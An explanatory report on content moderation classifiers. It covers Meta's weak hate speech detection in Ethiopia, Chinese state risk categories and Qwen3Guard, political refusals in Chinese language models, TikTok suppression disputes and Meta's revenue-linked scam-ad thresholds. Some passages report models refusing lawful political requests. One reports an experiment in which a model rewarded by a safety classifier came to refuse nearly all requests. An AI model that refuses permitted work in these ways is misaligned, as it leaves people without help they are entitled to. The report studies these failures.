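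Accounts differ on when Meta made Ethiopia a priority conflict. Ndegwa and Smith, who worked for Meta, wrote in November 2021 that the company had put Ethiopia in its highest risk category two years earlier. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation, dates this to 2021, after the war had started. Platformer's *The tier list*, which draws on the documents that Frances Haugen disclosed, counts Ethiopia among the countries at highest risk in 2020 but adds that Facebook had no hate speech or misinformation classifiers there.

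These accounts are easier to reconcile if Meta recognised the risk long before it had a working model. According to an estimate in one of the leaked notes, building hate speech classifiers and improving enforcement typically takes a year after a country becomes a priority. MultiLingual's *Facebook linguistic gaps allow hate speech to spread, don't match demographic realities* reports that Meta prioritised Amharic and Oromo in the first half of 2021. By 24 October 2021, *Our Approach to Maintaining a Safe Online Environment in Countries at Risk* (Sissons and Isaac, 2021) listed both among the languages with proactive hate speech detection. The classifiers therefore probably came into use during the first year of the war.

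| Language | Main area | Automatic hate speech detection by late 2021, according to Meta | Human reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amharic | Ethiopia, as the federal working language | Yes | Yes |
| Oromo | Ethiopia, with the most first-language speakers | Yes | Yes |
| Tigrinya | Tigray | Not listed | Yes |
| Somali | Eastern Ethiopia | Not listed | Yes |
| Burmese | Myanmar | Yes | Yes |

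Tigrinya, the main language of the region at the centre of the war, was not on the list. As with the missing Hebrew classifier, more hateful posts in Tigrinya would stay up, but automated moderation would make fewer mistakes against its speakers.

Ndegwa and Smith reported that Meta acted on more than 92,000 pieces of hate speech in Ethiopia between May and October 2021, and that its systems found about 98% of them before any user reported them. The 98% is a share of the posts Meta acted on, so it does not measure how much hate speech the systems missed. If Ethiopians had posted a million hateful items in those months, Meta would have acted on about 9% of them and could still have published the same 98% figure.

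Meta could also respond without deleting posts. Sissons and Isaac explain that in some crises the company shows suspect posts to fewer people while reviewers investigate, and that a post scored as 50% likely to break the rules may lose more of its audience than one scored at 25%. This avoids a sharp threshold but still depends on accurate scores.

A post from late October 2021 suggests that Amharic detection remained weak. *Why Facebook keeps failing in Ethiopia* (Zelalem and Guest, 2021) describes how an activist with more than 120,000 followers urged Ethiopians to murder their Tigrayan neighbours, whom he compared to thorns in a forest. Users shared the post nearly 900 times. A classifier may have missed the metaphor, or it may have flagged the post, which then waited for review.

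### Testing the system with advertisements

Global Witness's *‘Now is the time to kill’* describes a 2022 test of Facebook's detection of Amharic hate speech. The campaign group chose 12 real Facebook posts that called for people to be killed, starved or driven out, or compared them to animals, with equal numbers against the Amhara, Oromo and Tigrayans. It submitted the posts as advertisements, which it could delete before anyone saw them, and Facebook approved all 12. Meta acknowledged the mistake, but a week later the group submitted two more, and Facebook approved both within hours.

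Fourteen advertisements are a small sample, but all of them got through. A system that caught one in five such advertisements would let all 14 through only about 4% of the time, if it judged each independently. The researchers avoided ambiguous language, so subtle wording does not explain the failure.

The test shows that Facebook's checks on advertisements failed in Amharic, but it only suggests that detection in ordinary posts was poor. Global Witness concluded that detection in posts must be even worse, because Facebook claims to hold advertisements to a stricter standard. But the company may use different systems for the two. The researchers also submitted the text as images, which a system must convert to text before it can assess the words. Facebook had removed seven of the 12 original posts after people reported all 12.

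Facebook failed a similar Global Witness test in Burmese earlier that year, although Burmese was on Meta's list of languages with proactive detection. In 2024, Meta approved 14 of 22 hateful advertisements in Hindi, Gujarati, Kannada, Bengali and English, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. Meta approved the 14 even though the market was huge and it had had a hate speech classifier for Hindi since 2018 and for Bengali since 2020.

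### Amnesty's findings and the Kenyan lawsuit

Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence For My Father* (2023) concluded that Meta had contributed to serious abuses against Tigrayans between 2020 and 2022. Amnesty blamed both poor moderation and Facebook's business model, which depends on collecting users' data. According to the Addis Standard, Ethiopian civil society groups and human rights experts had repeatedly warned Meta about the danger.

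One of the dead was Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan professor who was killed after Facebook posts targeted him and revealed personal details. His death became the basis of a lawsuit against Meta in Kenya. A claim about one man and particular posts is easier to examine than one about hatred in general, but a court would still have to decide whether removing the posts would have saved him.

Nobody can calculate how many deaths better moderation would have prevented. Crisis Group, which studies armed conflicts, agrees that Meta underinvested in Ethiopia, as it had in Myanmar, but argues that algorithms and investment cannot fully solve some of the problems. For example, fact-checkers cannot quickly verify a rumour from a war zone.

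### What a small market pays for

One commercial explanation for the missing classifiers is that their cost is fixed, however little revenue a country brings in. If a hate speech classifier cost $2 million a year in any language, that would be 0.2% of revenue in a country with 200 million users who bring in $5 each, but 40% in a country with 5 million users who bring in $1 each. These figures are invented, but Meta noted that less than 10% of Ethiopians used Facebook.

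With a small budget, a company hires few annotators, who produce few labels, so the classifier misses more violations. It then flags fewer posts for reviewers, whose decisions help train the next version. Because the company records few violations, it may conclude that the country has no serious problem. In Sri Lanka, where anti-Muslim riots broke out in 2018, Facebook had two people to review posts in Sinhala, according to a consultancy that Meta hired.

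The documents that Haugen disclosed contain some evidence of how Facebook allocated staff time. According to an Atlantic article summarised in the National Endowment for Democracy's *Digital Directions* (2021), Facebook devoted 13% of its staff hours on misinformation to places outside the United States, where 90% of its users lived. That is about 60 times as many hours per user in the United States as elsewhere. The figure does not cover hate speech, so it is only indirect evidence of what Facebook spent on Ethiopian classifiers.

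Platformer also describes a ranking of countries that Facebook drew up at the end of 2019 for protecting elections.

| Tier | Countries | Protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Brazil, India, United States | "War rooms" with continuous monitoring |
| 1 | Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel, Italy | Similar, with fewer resources for enforcement |
| 2 | 22 others | No war rooms |
| 3 | The rest of the world | Review only of election material that moderators escalated |

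Advertising revenue cannot be the only reason for this ranking, because Iran, under American sanctions, presumably earned Facebook little from advertising. Sissons told Platformer that the company follows UN principles, which ask businesses to consider the scale and severity of a harm and whether they can remedy it. The documents show that cost also mattered. One note included a complaint that supporting at-risk countries was expensive, and recommended building classifiers where violence was continuing and relying on quicker tools where it was temporary. Platformer describes no document in which a manager rejected an Ethiopian classifier because Facebook earned too little there.

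Local revenue doesn't explain the response in Ukraine either, since Ukraine was one of Europe's poorer countries. Meta had several hundred people at a hub that moderated Eastern European content, so it could act on new instructions there more easily. In an open letter, 31 civil society groups said that platforms focus most on the United States and Western Europe because those governments may regulate them and the American press shapes their reputation. A Meta employee similarly told The Intercept that the company feared headlines about censoring Ukrainian freedom fighters. If they are right, commercial interests influenced the response in Ukraine through the company's reputation and the threat of regulation.

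### Newer models and languages with little data

Better tools now exist for some of these languages, but their quality is uneven. *From Detection to Counterspeech* (Chala, 2026) tested three classifiers on 838 Amharic and Oromo posts from Facebook, X and TikTok. All three were available to outside researchers, and the platforms' own models may perform differently. Perspective, Google's service for scoring toxic comments, supported neither language, so Chala gave it human translations into English.

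| Classifier | Language | Share of hate speech caught | Share of flagged posts that were hate speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perspective, on English translations | Both | 10% | 100% |
| AfroXLMR, a model for African languages trained on Amharic examples | Amharic | 64% | 91% |
| AfroXLMR, the same model | Oromo | 17% | 94% |
| Amharic mBERT | Amharic | 56% | 86% |

The second model was trained on labelled hate speech in Amharic but not in Oromo, which largely explains the fall from 64% to 17%. Annotators could reduce that gap by labelling Oromo posts, but labels alone may not be enough. Amharic mBERT performed much worse on Chala's posts than on its developers' test data, probably because political posts in Ethiopia rely on sarcasm, proverbs and changing references to groups.

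Chala's conclusion that under-enforcement is the main error holds for the sample, but 71% of the posts in it were hate speech, far more than in ordinary traffic. AfroXLMR wrongly flagged 20 of the 139 harmless Amharic posts, or 14%. At the same error rates, if 100 of 10,000 live posts were hateful, it would catch 64 of them and wrongly flag about 1,400 harmless posts. The real number of wrong flags would probably be lower, because Chala's harmless posts were mostly about politics and therefore harder to classify than everyday ones, but over-enforcement could still be serious.

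Of the 20 posts that AfroXLMR wrongly flagged, 17 were counterspeech, written to oppose hatred. Some of the Ethiopian fact-checkers and activists Chala interviewed now avoid quoting the abuse they answer, because they expect the system to react to the words.

Where classifiers are weak, platforms depend more on user reports, which political groups can exploit. Chala's interviewees described rival camps in Ethiopia that organise mass reports against each other's posts. A platform with few reviewers who know the language will struggle to distinguish such a campaign from genuine complaints, and Meta's staff cuts in 2026 are likely to make this problem worse. If the platform then uses the resulting removals as training labels, the better-organised camp can influence what the next classifier treats as hate speech.

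## Chinese state categories in training data, and the dispute over TikTok

The American government influenced Meta's training labels indirectly, through a sanctions list that the company copied into its own rules, but the Chinese government writes the categories itself and expects AI companies to build classifiers that cover them. Chinese companies release models that developers anywhere can download, and one of them, ByteDance, created TikTok. The categories could therefore affect what people outside China read, though the evidence is stronger for the models than for TikTok.

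### The list of 31 risks

The central document is *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), by TC260, the cybersecurity committee of China's standards administration. It applies to companies that offer chatbots and other generative AI to the public in mainland China. These companies assess their own services against it and submit the results when they register with the authorities.

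An appendix lists 31 risks. Many would be familiar to moderators anywhere, such as age or sex discrimination, breaches of privacy and copyright infringement. The first eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, undermining national unity and harming the image of the state. Spreading false and harmful information is a separate item, so an accurate report might still count as harming the state's image. Whoever writes the labelling policy has to decide whether, for example, a true story about a collapsed school does so.

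Companies must turn the list into keywords and test questions. The keyword library should contain at least 10,000 terms, including at least 200 for each of the first eight risks and 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. These category minimums add up to 2,500, so the company chooses what most of the library covers. It also writes 2,000 questions that might draw out a forbidden answer, 500 that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. Any classifier the company uses to filter training data or check the model's answers must cover all 31 risks.

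| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Required result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% free of the 31 risks |
| Training data, with keywords and classifiers | 10% of the data | 98% free of the 31 risks |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions for each of three checking methods | 90% free of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
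| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The last two rows limit both misses and false positives. A company cannot pass by making its model refuse everything about politics, because the questions the model should answer cover China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". The model has to discuss these subjects without producing any of the 31 risks. The resulting answers may affect users more than refusals would, since users can tell from a refusal that something is missing.

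The pass rates are less strict than they look. A test needs only 50 of its 2,000 risky questions, or 2.5%, to cover each of the first eight risks, so a model could in principle fail every question about separatism and still score 97.5%. But companies have other reasons to be strict. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) mentions reports that the authorities ordered two AI sites to stop operating in July 2023 for failing to meet legal requirements.

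The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard based on TC260-003 that took effect on 1 November 2025. It keeps the 31 risks and the 90% pass rate for answers but moves the keyword and question banks to an appendix of reference methods. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it. The limit on unnecessary refusals suits companies that want to sell useful chatbots, though the text does not record who asked for it. The standard's American translators, at Georgetown University, were unsure how far China could enforce the stricter parts while its AI companies were competing so fiercely.

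### The dataset on an unsecured server

In early 2025, Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found a large collection of Chinese articles on a server that anyone could open. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) puts its size at 300 gigabytes and 133,000 items. Each article came with the same instruction for a language model to act as a "data annotator for public sentiment management" and assign the article to one of 38 categories.

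The China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, examined a small part of the collection. The categories ranged from culture and sports to politics, and the instruction gave the highest priority to military matters, social developments and current affairs. Social developments included emergencies and disputes over people's livelihoods. Taiwan's political situation, listed under current affairs, was the only specific example in the list.

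The files show only that somebody was using a language model to label articles. Labels like these can train a smaller classifier, and China Media Project thinks this kind of automation is replacing human reviewers, but the files do not establish that anyone trained a classifier on these labels. The categories describe topics rather than violations. The articles included a bulletin about goodwill between Indian and Chinese soldiers, which was part of a state media campaign, so a system that deleted everything in the military category would delete some of the government's own publicity. The purpose stated in the instruction is public opinion monitoring, which means tracking what people discuss so that the authorities can respond, sometimes by removing it.

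The dataset's ownership is also uncertain. The server had links to Baidu, but China Media Project could not confirm that the company had produced the dataset, and found no official regulation that used the three priority categories. A company might have designed the categories for paying customers. Monitoring public opinion has been a business in China since about 2008, and in 2013 the newspaper Southern Weekly reported that local governments made up 57% of the industry's clients. A supplier with such clients has a commercial reason to guess what officials will worry about, even without an official list.

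### Qwen3Guard

Qwen3Guard is a family of moderation models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Anyone can download them, and they support 119 languages and dialects. The models rate a user's request or a chatbot's reply as safe, controversial or unsafe, and assign a category of harm. One of the nine categories is "Politically Sensitive Topics".

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) defines this category as deliberately creating or spreading demonstrably false information about government actions, historical events or public figures, where this could deceive the public or harm society. A question about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square would be safe under this definition, as would most criticism of any government. The definition is much narrower than the list of 31 risks, which Alibaba's cloud division helped to draft.

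However, the training data may not have matched this definition. It contained more than 1.19 million examples, some written by people and others by models. Several of Alibaba's own Qwen models labelled them by vote, with a small set of human labels as a reference. If those models already treated discussion of Taiwan as risky, their votes could have trained Qwen3Guard to apply a broader definition of sensitive content.

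The team trained stricter and looser versions of the classifier, using different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, and applied the label "controversial" to cases on which those versions disagreed. A platform can then choose, much as it would set a threshold, between a strict mode that treats controversial posts as unsafe and a loose mode that lets them through.

The team also tested the models on its own set of 1,412 Chinese prompts about politically sensitive topics, 862 of which it labelled harmful. It reported an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 88.6 out of 100 for the largest Qwen3Guard model in strict mode, and scores between 5.7 and 48.3 for seven moderation models from other developers. A model that flagged every prompt would have scored 76. The lowest score, for a model from the American chipmaker Nvidia, implies that it caught fewer than one in 20 of the prompts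 labelled harmful.

The other models may have been bad at recognising political falsehoods in Chinese, or Alibaba may have labelled as harmful what other companies consider ordinary political talk. The scores fit both explanations, and a reader would need to see the prompts to choose between them.

A test from Taiwan gives some support to the second explanation. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026), by employees of the Taiwanese company Chunghwa Telecom, reports how several moderation models handled 665 prompts, most of them from Taiwanese chatbot conversations and a popular discussion forum. Of the 532 harmless prompts, Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 21 in strict mode, and 18 of those were about politics. One asked the chatbot to speak as Tsai Ing-wen, a former president of Taiwan, and make a neutral statement about the war in Ukraine and what it meant for the island. A strict reader could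 call an invented presidential statement false information about a public figure, but the Taiwanese annotators considered it normal civic discussion.

Overall, Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged fewer harmless prompts than OpenAI's open moderation model, at about 4% in strict mode and roughly a third of that in loose mode, compared with 7%. A notable number of its mistakes concerned politics, but 18 mistakes can't be converted into an error rate without knowing how many harmless political prompts were in the test. Chu and colleagues were also presenting their own rival model, which they had trained on data from the same sources as the test.

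A forum in Taipei that used Qwen3Guard could switch to loose mode or ignore flags in the political category. Ignoring those flags would not help if the model put political posts in another category, such as unethical acts. The influence is harder to remove when a developer uses Qwen3Guard to train a different model. In an experiment by the Qwen team, a small model earned a reward whenever Qwen3Guard classified its answer as safe, and its refusals rose from 12.9% of test requests to 96.6%. When the team also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals, the rate fell to 5.3%. Any political caution in Qwen3Guard could pass into a new model in the same way, though the experiment did not measure this, and the new model would have no category label to switch off.

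### Where the restrictions sit in Chinese models

A company can restrict a chatbot by putting filters around the model or by training the model to avoid a subject. Someone who downloads the model gets the effects of the training but not the filters.

In March 2025, Ablove and colleagues tested the filters on chatbots from Baidu, DeepSeek, ByteDance, Moonshot and Alibaba with 80 sensitive queries, each in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese. They found filters on the user's question, on the model's answer and on the web searches used to produce it. The question filters were very consistent, but the answer filters often gave different results when the researchers repeated a query. Sometimes the model had written an almost complete answer, which reached the user's computer before the service withdrew it.

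Other restrictions are in the models themselves. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's R1 avoids politically charged questions in several languages, as do models trained to imitate it. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a feature, a recognisable pattern of internal activity, that corresponds to alignment with the Chinese government in both R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. A moderation classifier built on such a model may therefore inherit its political bias, even if the developers write their own policy.

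In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) measured how much the restrictions affect what models will write. They asked models for social media posts promoting 50 uncontroversial facts, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics, and 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as the mass detention of Uyghurs. They worded each request in four ways.

| Model | Developer's country | Wrote the post, uncontroversial facts | Wrote the post, claims critical of China |
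| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 96% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 96% | 41% |
| Kimi K3 | China | 88% | 24% |
| GLM 5.2 | China | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | United States | 95% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | United States | 70% | 83% |

The OpenAI model's drop of 18 points suggests that a general caution about accusations explains some of the difference, though it could not explain a drop of 78 points. But GLM 5.2, also from a Chinese company, wrote almost all the posts, so a model's country of origin does not determine its behavior. For Kimi K3, the company's own filter blocked 55 of the 200 requests critical of China, which accounts for about a third of the posts the model failed to write.

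Models from two countries differ in many ways besides politics, which weakens comparisons between them. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, first compared how four Chinese and four American models responded to harmful requests. The gap in refusals between the two countries' models was 18.4 points larger for political requests than for others. But about a quarter of the possible ways to assign the eight models to the two countries would have produced a difference at least that large. When they left out two permissive American models, the difference vanished.

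Their better experiment compared each model's responses to requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The same petition might be set in Beijing, Washington or an invented town. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. General caution cannot explain this, because the requests were otherwise identical.

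Requests that involved organising people also increased refusals more than criticism of the government did, even when the campaign supported the government. Earlier research had found the same priority among censors of Chinese social media, who left up much criticism but removed posts that might lead people to act together. The models were less selective and also refused some criticism that involved no organising. Liu and colleagues could not tell whether this pattern came from regulation, the training data or the companies' own choices.

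A government can influence a model's training data without giving the developer any instructions. State media publish large amounts of free text, which developers collect with other text from the web. In an experiment described by Fortune (2026), researchers further trained a model on 64,000 examples of text scripted by the Chinese state. The original model's answers described China as an autocracy, while the retrained model's answers described it as democratic and cited the Communist Party's idea of "people's democracy". American models can learn from the same material, and Claude Sonnet's answers about China's leaders and institutions were more favourable in Chinese than in English 68.8% of the time.

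The effects can also spread to subjects Beijing may never have considered. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) reports that some Chinese models, asked about human rights or ethnic minorities in another country, recited China's official positions instead. If a platform used such a model to judge posts about a minority in Europe, China's position on Xinjiang might influence the decisions. But most of these experiments measured what models write rather than which posts they would remove.

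### TikTok's old guidelines

TikTok does not operate in mainland China, where ByteDance runs a separate app called Douyin, so the Chinese standard does not bind it. ByteDance has been suspected of applying Beijing's categories abroad anyway. The clearest evidence is the moderation guidelines that The Guardian published in September 2019, which required moderators to act against videos about Tiananmen Square, Tibetan independence and Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans.

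Most of these instructions were written as general rules. One prohibited criticism of any country's political system, such as the separation of powers or socialism. Another prohibited distorting history and listed Tiananmen beside the Cambodian genocide and the 1998 riots in Indonesia. Moderators deleted the worst violations and made others visible only to the person who had posted them, who might never learn of the restriction.

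ByteDance replied that it had retired these guidelines in May 2019, before the leak. It said that TikTok had taken a blunt approach to avoiding conflict in its early days, and that the new rules did not single out countries or issues. A wish to avoid conflict could explain a general ban on political arguments, but it explains less well why the examples included the subjects that Chinese censors care about most. The guidelines are good evidence of political influence on TikTok's written rules at that time, but they were instructions to people and don't describe how TikTok trained its classifiers. As with Meta's old rule on *shaheed*, classifiers trained under the guidelines could have stayed in use after the guidelines were retired.

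### The hashtag studies

In December 2023, the Network Contagion Research Institute, a group affiliated with Rutgers University, compared how often hashtags appeared on Instagram and TikTok. For pop stars and American politics, Instagram had roughly twice as many posts as TikTok. For Tibet, the Uyghurs and the Hong Kong protests, the ratio was many times higher. The institute said there was a strong possibility that TikTok promoted or suppressed content based on whether it suited the Chinese government's interests.

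Paul Matzko of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the counts covered each platform's whole history. Instagram started in 2010, years before TikTok, and had far more users when some of these events were in the news. If Instagram had ten times as many users as TikTok during a protest, and users of both apps were equally likely to post about it, Instagram would have ten times as many posts on the protest even if TikTok removed none. For a singer who became famous later, when the apps were closer in size, the ratio might be two to one.

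Hashtag counts also depend on where people use each app. India banned TikTok in 2020, so hashtags about Kashmir, which India and Pakistan both claim, would be scarcer on TikTok whatever ByteDance did. TikTok similarly argued that users create hashtags, not the company. It then blocked searches for many political hashtags in the tool the researchers had used, which made the study harder to repeat or correct.

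The institute's later experiment avoided some of these problems. Its researchers opened new accounts on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, posing as American teenagers, and searched for terms such as "Tiananmen" and "Uyghur". They reported in Frontiers in Social Psychology in 2025 that a smaller share of the videos on TikTok were critical of the Chinese government than on the other platforms. TikTok's users liked and commented on the critical videos more than on the favourable ones, so a lack of interest does not explain the difference.

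TikTok objected that invented accounts following a script do not behave like real users. A stronger objection is that search rankings may depend on factors such as how long people watch, and that TikTok may have more tourism videos from Xinjiang for reasons unrelated to moderation. The institute also surveyed Americans and found that heavy TikTok users had a better opinion of China's human rights record. People who already liked China may have been more willing to use a Chinese-owned app, so the survey cannot show that TikTok changed their minds. Researchers could test for suppression directly by posting matched videos on sensitive and ordinary subjects and comparing how many people TikTok showed them to.

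### The American joint venture

In 2024, Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American operation or see the app banned. After several delays, a joint venture took over the operation in January 2026. Its leading investors were the software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX. ByteDance kept just under 20%.

The venture has authority over moderation rules and decisions for American users. It licenses the recommendation algorithm from ByteDance and agreed to retrain it on American users' data under Oracle's supervision. ByteDance still controls TikTok's global business, which kept advertising and online shopping. The Chinese government lost its most direct route to American moderation decisions, although the venture still uses an algorithm that ByteDance designed. The arrangement also raised a new suspicion, because Oracle's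 co-founder, Larry Ellison, is an ally of President Trump.

Users began complaining within days. After federal agents shot and killed Alex Pretti during an immigration operation in Minneapolis on 24 January, some users reported that their videos about the killing or the immigration authorities were getting no views. Others could not send private messages containing the name of Jeffrey Epstein, the sex offender whose past friendship with Trump was a political issue. The venture blamed a power failure at an American data centre, which it said had made uploads fail and view counts show zero. Oracle confirmed that bad weather had cut power at one of its sites.

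A power failure would affect cooking videos as much as political ones. Users who had just posted about a killing by federal agents would be more likely to notice and to suspect censorship, as Palestinian users did when a fault stopped Instagram reposts in May 2021. The outage explains the blocking of messages containing Epstein's name less well, if users could send other words at the same time. The venture said it had no rule against the name and was investigating. A safety filter that associated the name with child abuse could have blocked the messages without any political instruction.

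On 26 January, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced a review of whether TikTok was breaking state law by suppressing content critical of Trump. His office said it had confirmed instances of such suppression. Newsom, a Democrat and one of Trump's most prominent opponents, had a political interest in the accusation, and a technical fault could also explain why a critical video reached nobody. Investigators could use the venture's records to distinguish suppression from a fault by comparing political and non-political videos uploaded in the same hours and checking whether anyone had changed a filter or a threshold that weekend.

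## Meta's scam advertising: a threshold set against revenue

Reporters covering Meta's advertising business obtained internal documents that discuss both the threshold for banning fraudsters and the revenue at stake, whereas researchers studying TikTok had to infer motives from hashtags and search results. Reuters began publishing the documents' contents in November 2025. Its reporting won a Pulitzer Prize and is reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

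According to the documents, Meta projected in late 2024 that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of its revenue that year, about $16 billion. Its staff estimated that every day users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads, which showed clear signs of fraud. Meta earned about $7 billion a year from these ads.

Meta sells ads by auction, and before the bidding its systems calculate the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud. The company banned an advertiser only if this probability was at least 95%. Likely scammers who scored lower could keep advertising but had to pay more to win, which Meta called a "penalty bid". Suppose a fake investment adviser scores 90% and has to pay $15 for a place that would cost an honest shop $10. Users see fewer of his ads if he can't afford the higher price, but Meta earns more from each ad he does buy.

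Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, said that tests after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. If so, penalty bids did not increase Meta's income overall. But the fraudsters whose scams make the most money are best able to pay the penalty.

### What 95% implies

Under the threshold formula, banning advertisers only when the estimated probability of fraud reaches 95% means counting a wrongful ban as 19 times as bad as a missed fraudster. Meta's thresholds for hiding Instagram comments were much lower.

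| Decision | Threshold | Cost of a wrongful action, relative to a miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banning an advertiser for fraud | 95% | 19 |
| Hiding a comment, normally | 80% | 4 |
| Hiding a comment in part of the Middle East, October 2023 | 40% | 2/3 |
| Hiding a comment in the Palestinian territories, October 2023 | 25% | 1/3 |

If Meta's systems gave 1,000 advertisers a calibrated fraud score of 90%, 900 of them would be fraudsters and 100 would be honest, and Meta would ban none of them. If 1,000 comments had the same score for hostility, Meta would hide them all, even at its normal threshold.

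Some of this gap is reasonable. A ban can ruin a small business that finds its customers on Facebook, while hiding a comment does its author little harm. The 95% rule applies to banning advertisers, and the threshold for removing a single ad may be lower. When Jeff Horwitz, the Reuters reporter, tested the system with an ordinary account, Meta shut down his flagged ad immediately. The threshold for disabling a user's account would be a closer comparison, but the reporting does not give it. The fraud scores might also have been too high, in which case a cautious threshold would have protected many honest advertisers.

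However, both thresholds also suit Meta's finances. Meta earns money from the fraudsters it misses, while their victims bear the loss, and wrongly hiding a comment costs the company almost nothing. The articles do not explain why Meta chose 95%, so the threshold alone isn't enough to show that Meta based it on revenue. Other documents provide more direct evidence.

### The limit on lost revenue

In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, according to a February document. That was about $135 million out of $90 billion. The manager in charge urged caution, writing, "We have specific revenue guardrails."

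The limit covered revenue lost from blocking scams and from blocking honest ads by mistake. A more accurate classifier would therefore have let the team block more fraud, but even with a perfect one, the team could have blocked only ads worth 0.15% of revenue, about one seventieth of the 10.1% that Meta attributed to scams and banned goods.

The limit is hard to reconcile with Meta's targets. Executives planned to reduce that 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, to 6% by the end of 2026 and to 5.8% in 2027. The first reduction, 2.8 percentage points, is almost 19 times the limit. Perhaps the limit applied only to one team's work. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, though the manager's message suggests the team was expected to respect it.

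According to a document from November 2024, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that carried a higher legal risk, such as those impersonating a brand or a public figure. The document concluded that this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement. Elsewhere, Meta anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion. The November document also recorded that the company's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation, rather than voluntarily agree to vet advertisers more thoroughly. No comparable record has emerged for the missing Hebrew or Ethiopian classifiers, so a commercial motive there is only an inference.

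Revenue also seems to have affected the exceptions. Meta's systems had to flag a small advertiser for financial fraud at least eight times before the company blocked it, while some "High Value Accounts" collected more than 500 strikes and stayed open.

Many scams would have stayed up at any threshold, because Meta's written rules did not cover them and a classifier trained under those rules would have learned not to flag them. Police in Singapore sent the company 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff found that only 23% broke its policies. The rest violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter", according to an internal presentation. They included offers of 80% off a designer brand and ads for fake concert tickets.

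In 2022, Meta rated scam ads as a "low severity" problem. It told staff to focus on scammers who posed as celebrities or major brands, because these scams could reduce revenue by upsetting public figures and advertisers, who had more influence than ordinary victims. Safety staff estimated in 2023 that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. The company hoped to reduce that share to 75%.

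### Meta's reply

Stone said that the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said that Meta had later found the true share to be lower, but he declined to give the new figure. He also said that Meta had made the estimate to justify planned spending against fraud, and that it then spent the money.

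He denied that Meta's policy was to act only when regulators forced it to, and said that penalty bids were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. He said the company had cut user reports of scam ads by 58% in 18 months, removed more than 134 million scam ads so far in 2025, and expanded the staff working on the problem despite layoffs. Meta fights scams, he said, because neither users nor legitimate advertisers want them. The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads* later quoted David Agranovich, who directs Meta's work against organised threats, who also argued that scams are bad for business because they undermine trust in advertising.

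The argument about trust is plausible over the long run, but it does not explain a six-month limit on lost revenue. User reports could have fallen because there were fewer scams, or because users had stopped reporting to a company that rejected most of their complaints. The 10.1% estimate may well be too high, but the narrower $7 billion figure covers only ads with clear signs of fraud, and Stone's published reply did not specifically dispute it.

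### Advertisers from China

In December 2025, Horwitz and his colleague Engen Tham reported on Meta's advertisers in China. The Chinese government bans its citizens from Facebook and Instagram but allows Chinese companies to advertise there to foreigners. Meta earned $18.4 billion from these companies in 2024, more than a tenth of its total revenue. Meta staff calculated that about 19% of this money came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content.

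Meta set up a team to deal with the problem, which reduced the share of banned ads from 19% to 9% in the second half of 2024. According to a document from late that year, the team was "asked to pause" because of a change in strategy and "follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg). Meta disbanded the team and resumed accepting new Chinese advertising agencies. By mid-2025, the share had risen to about 16%.

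Stone said that the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure. He said Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. Reuters could not establish what Zuckerberg had said. But Meta had halved banned ads before they rose again, so it knew how to reduce them, and the later rise cannot be blamed only on clever fraudsters or weak technology.

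An exemption also helped the fraudsters. Meta sells most of its ads in China through 11 large agencies. When its systems flagged an ad from one of them, the ad stayed up until a person reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. Meta called this "mistake prevention". Like the cross-check programme for selected users, it prevented wrongful removals but left scams up for longer. According to one document, the delay gave scammers enough time to reach a huge audience.

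In May 2025, Meta staff examined 800 Chinese advertising accounts that had brought in $28 million from banned ads in a month. More than 75% of the spending came from accounts with this protection. When an employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". After checking that colleagues in charge of advertising growth did not object, the team proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the monthly total.

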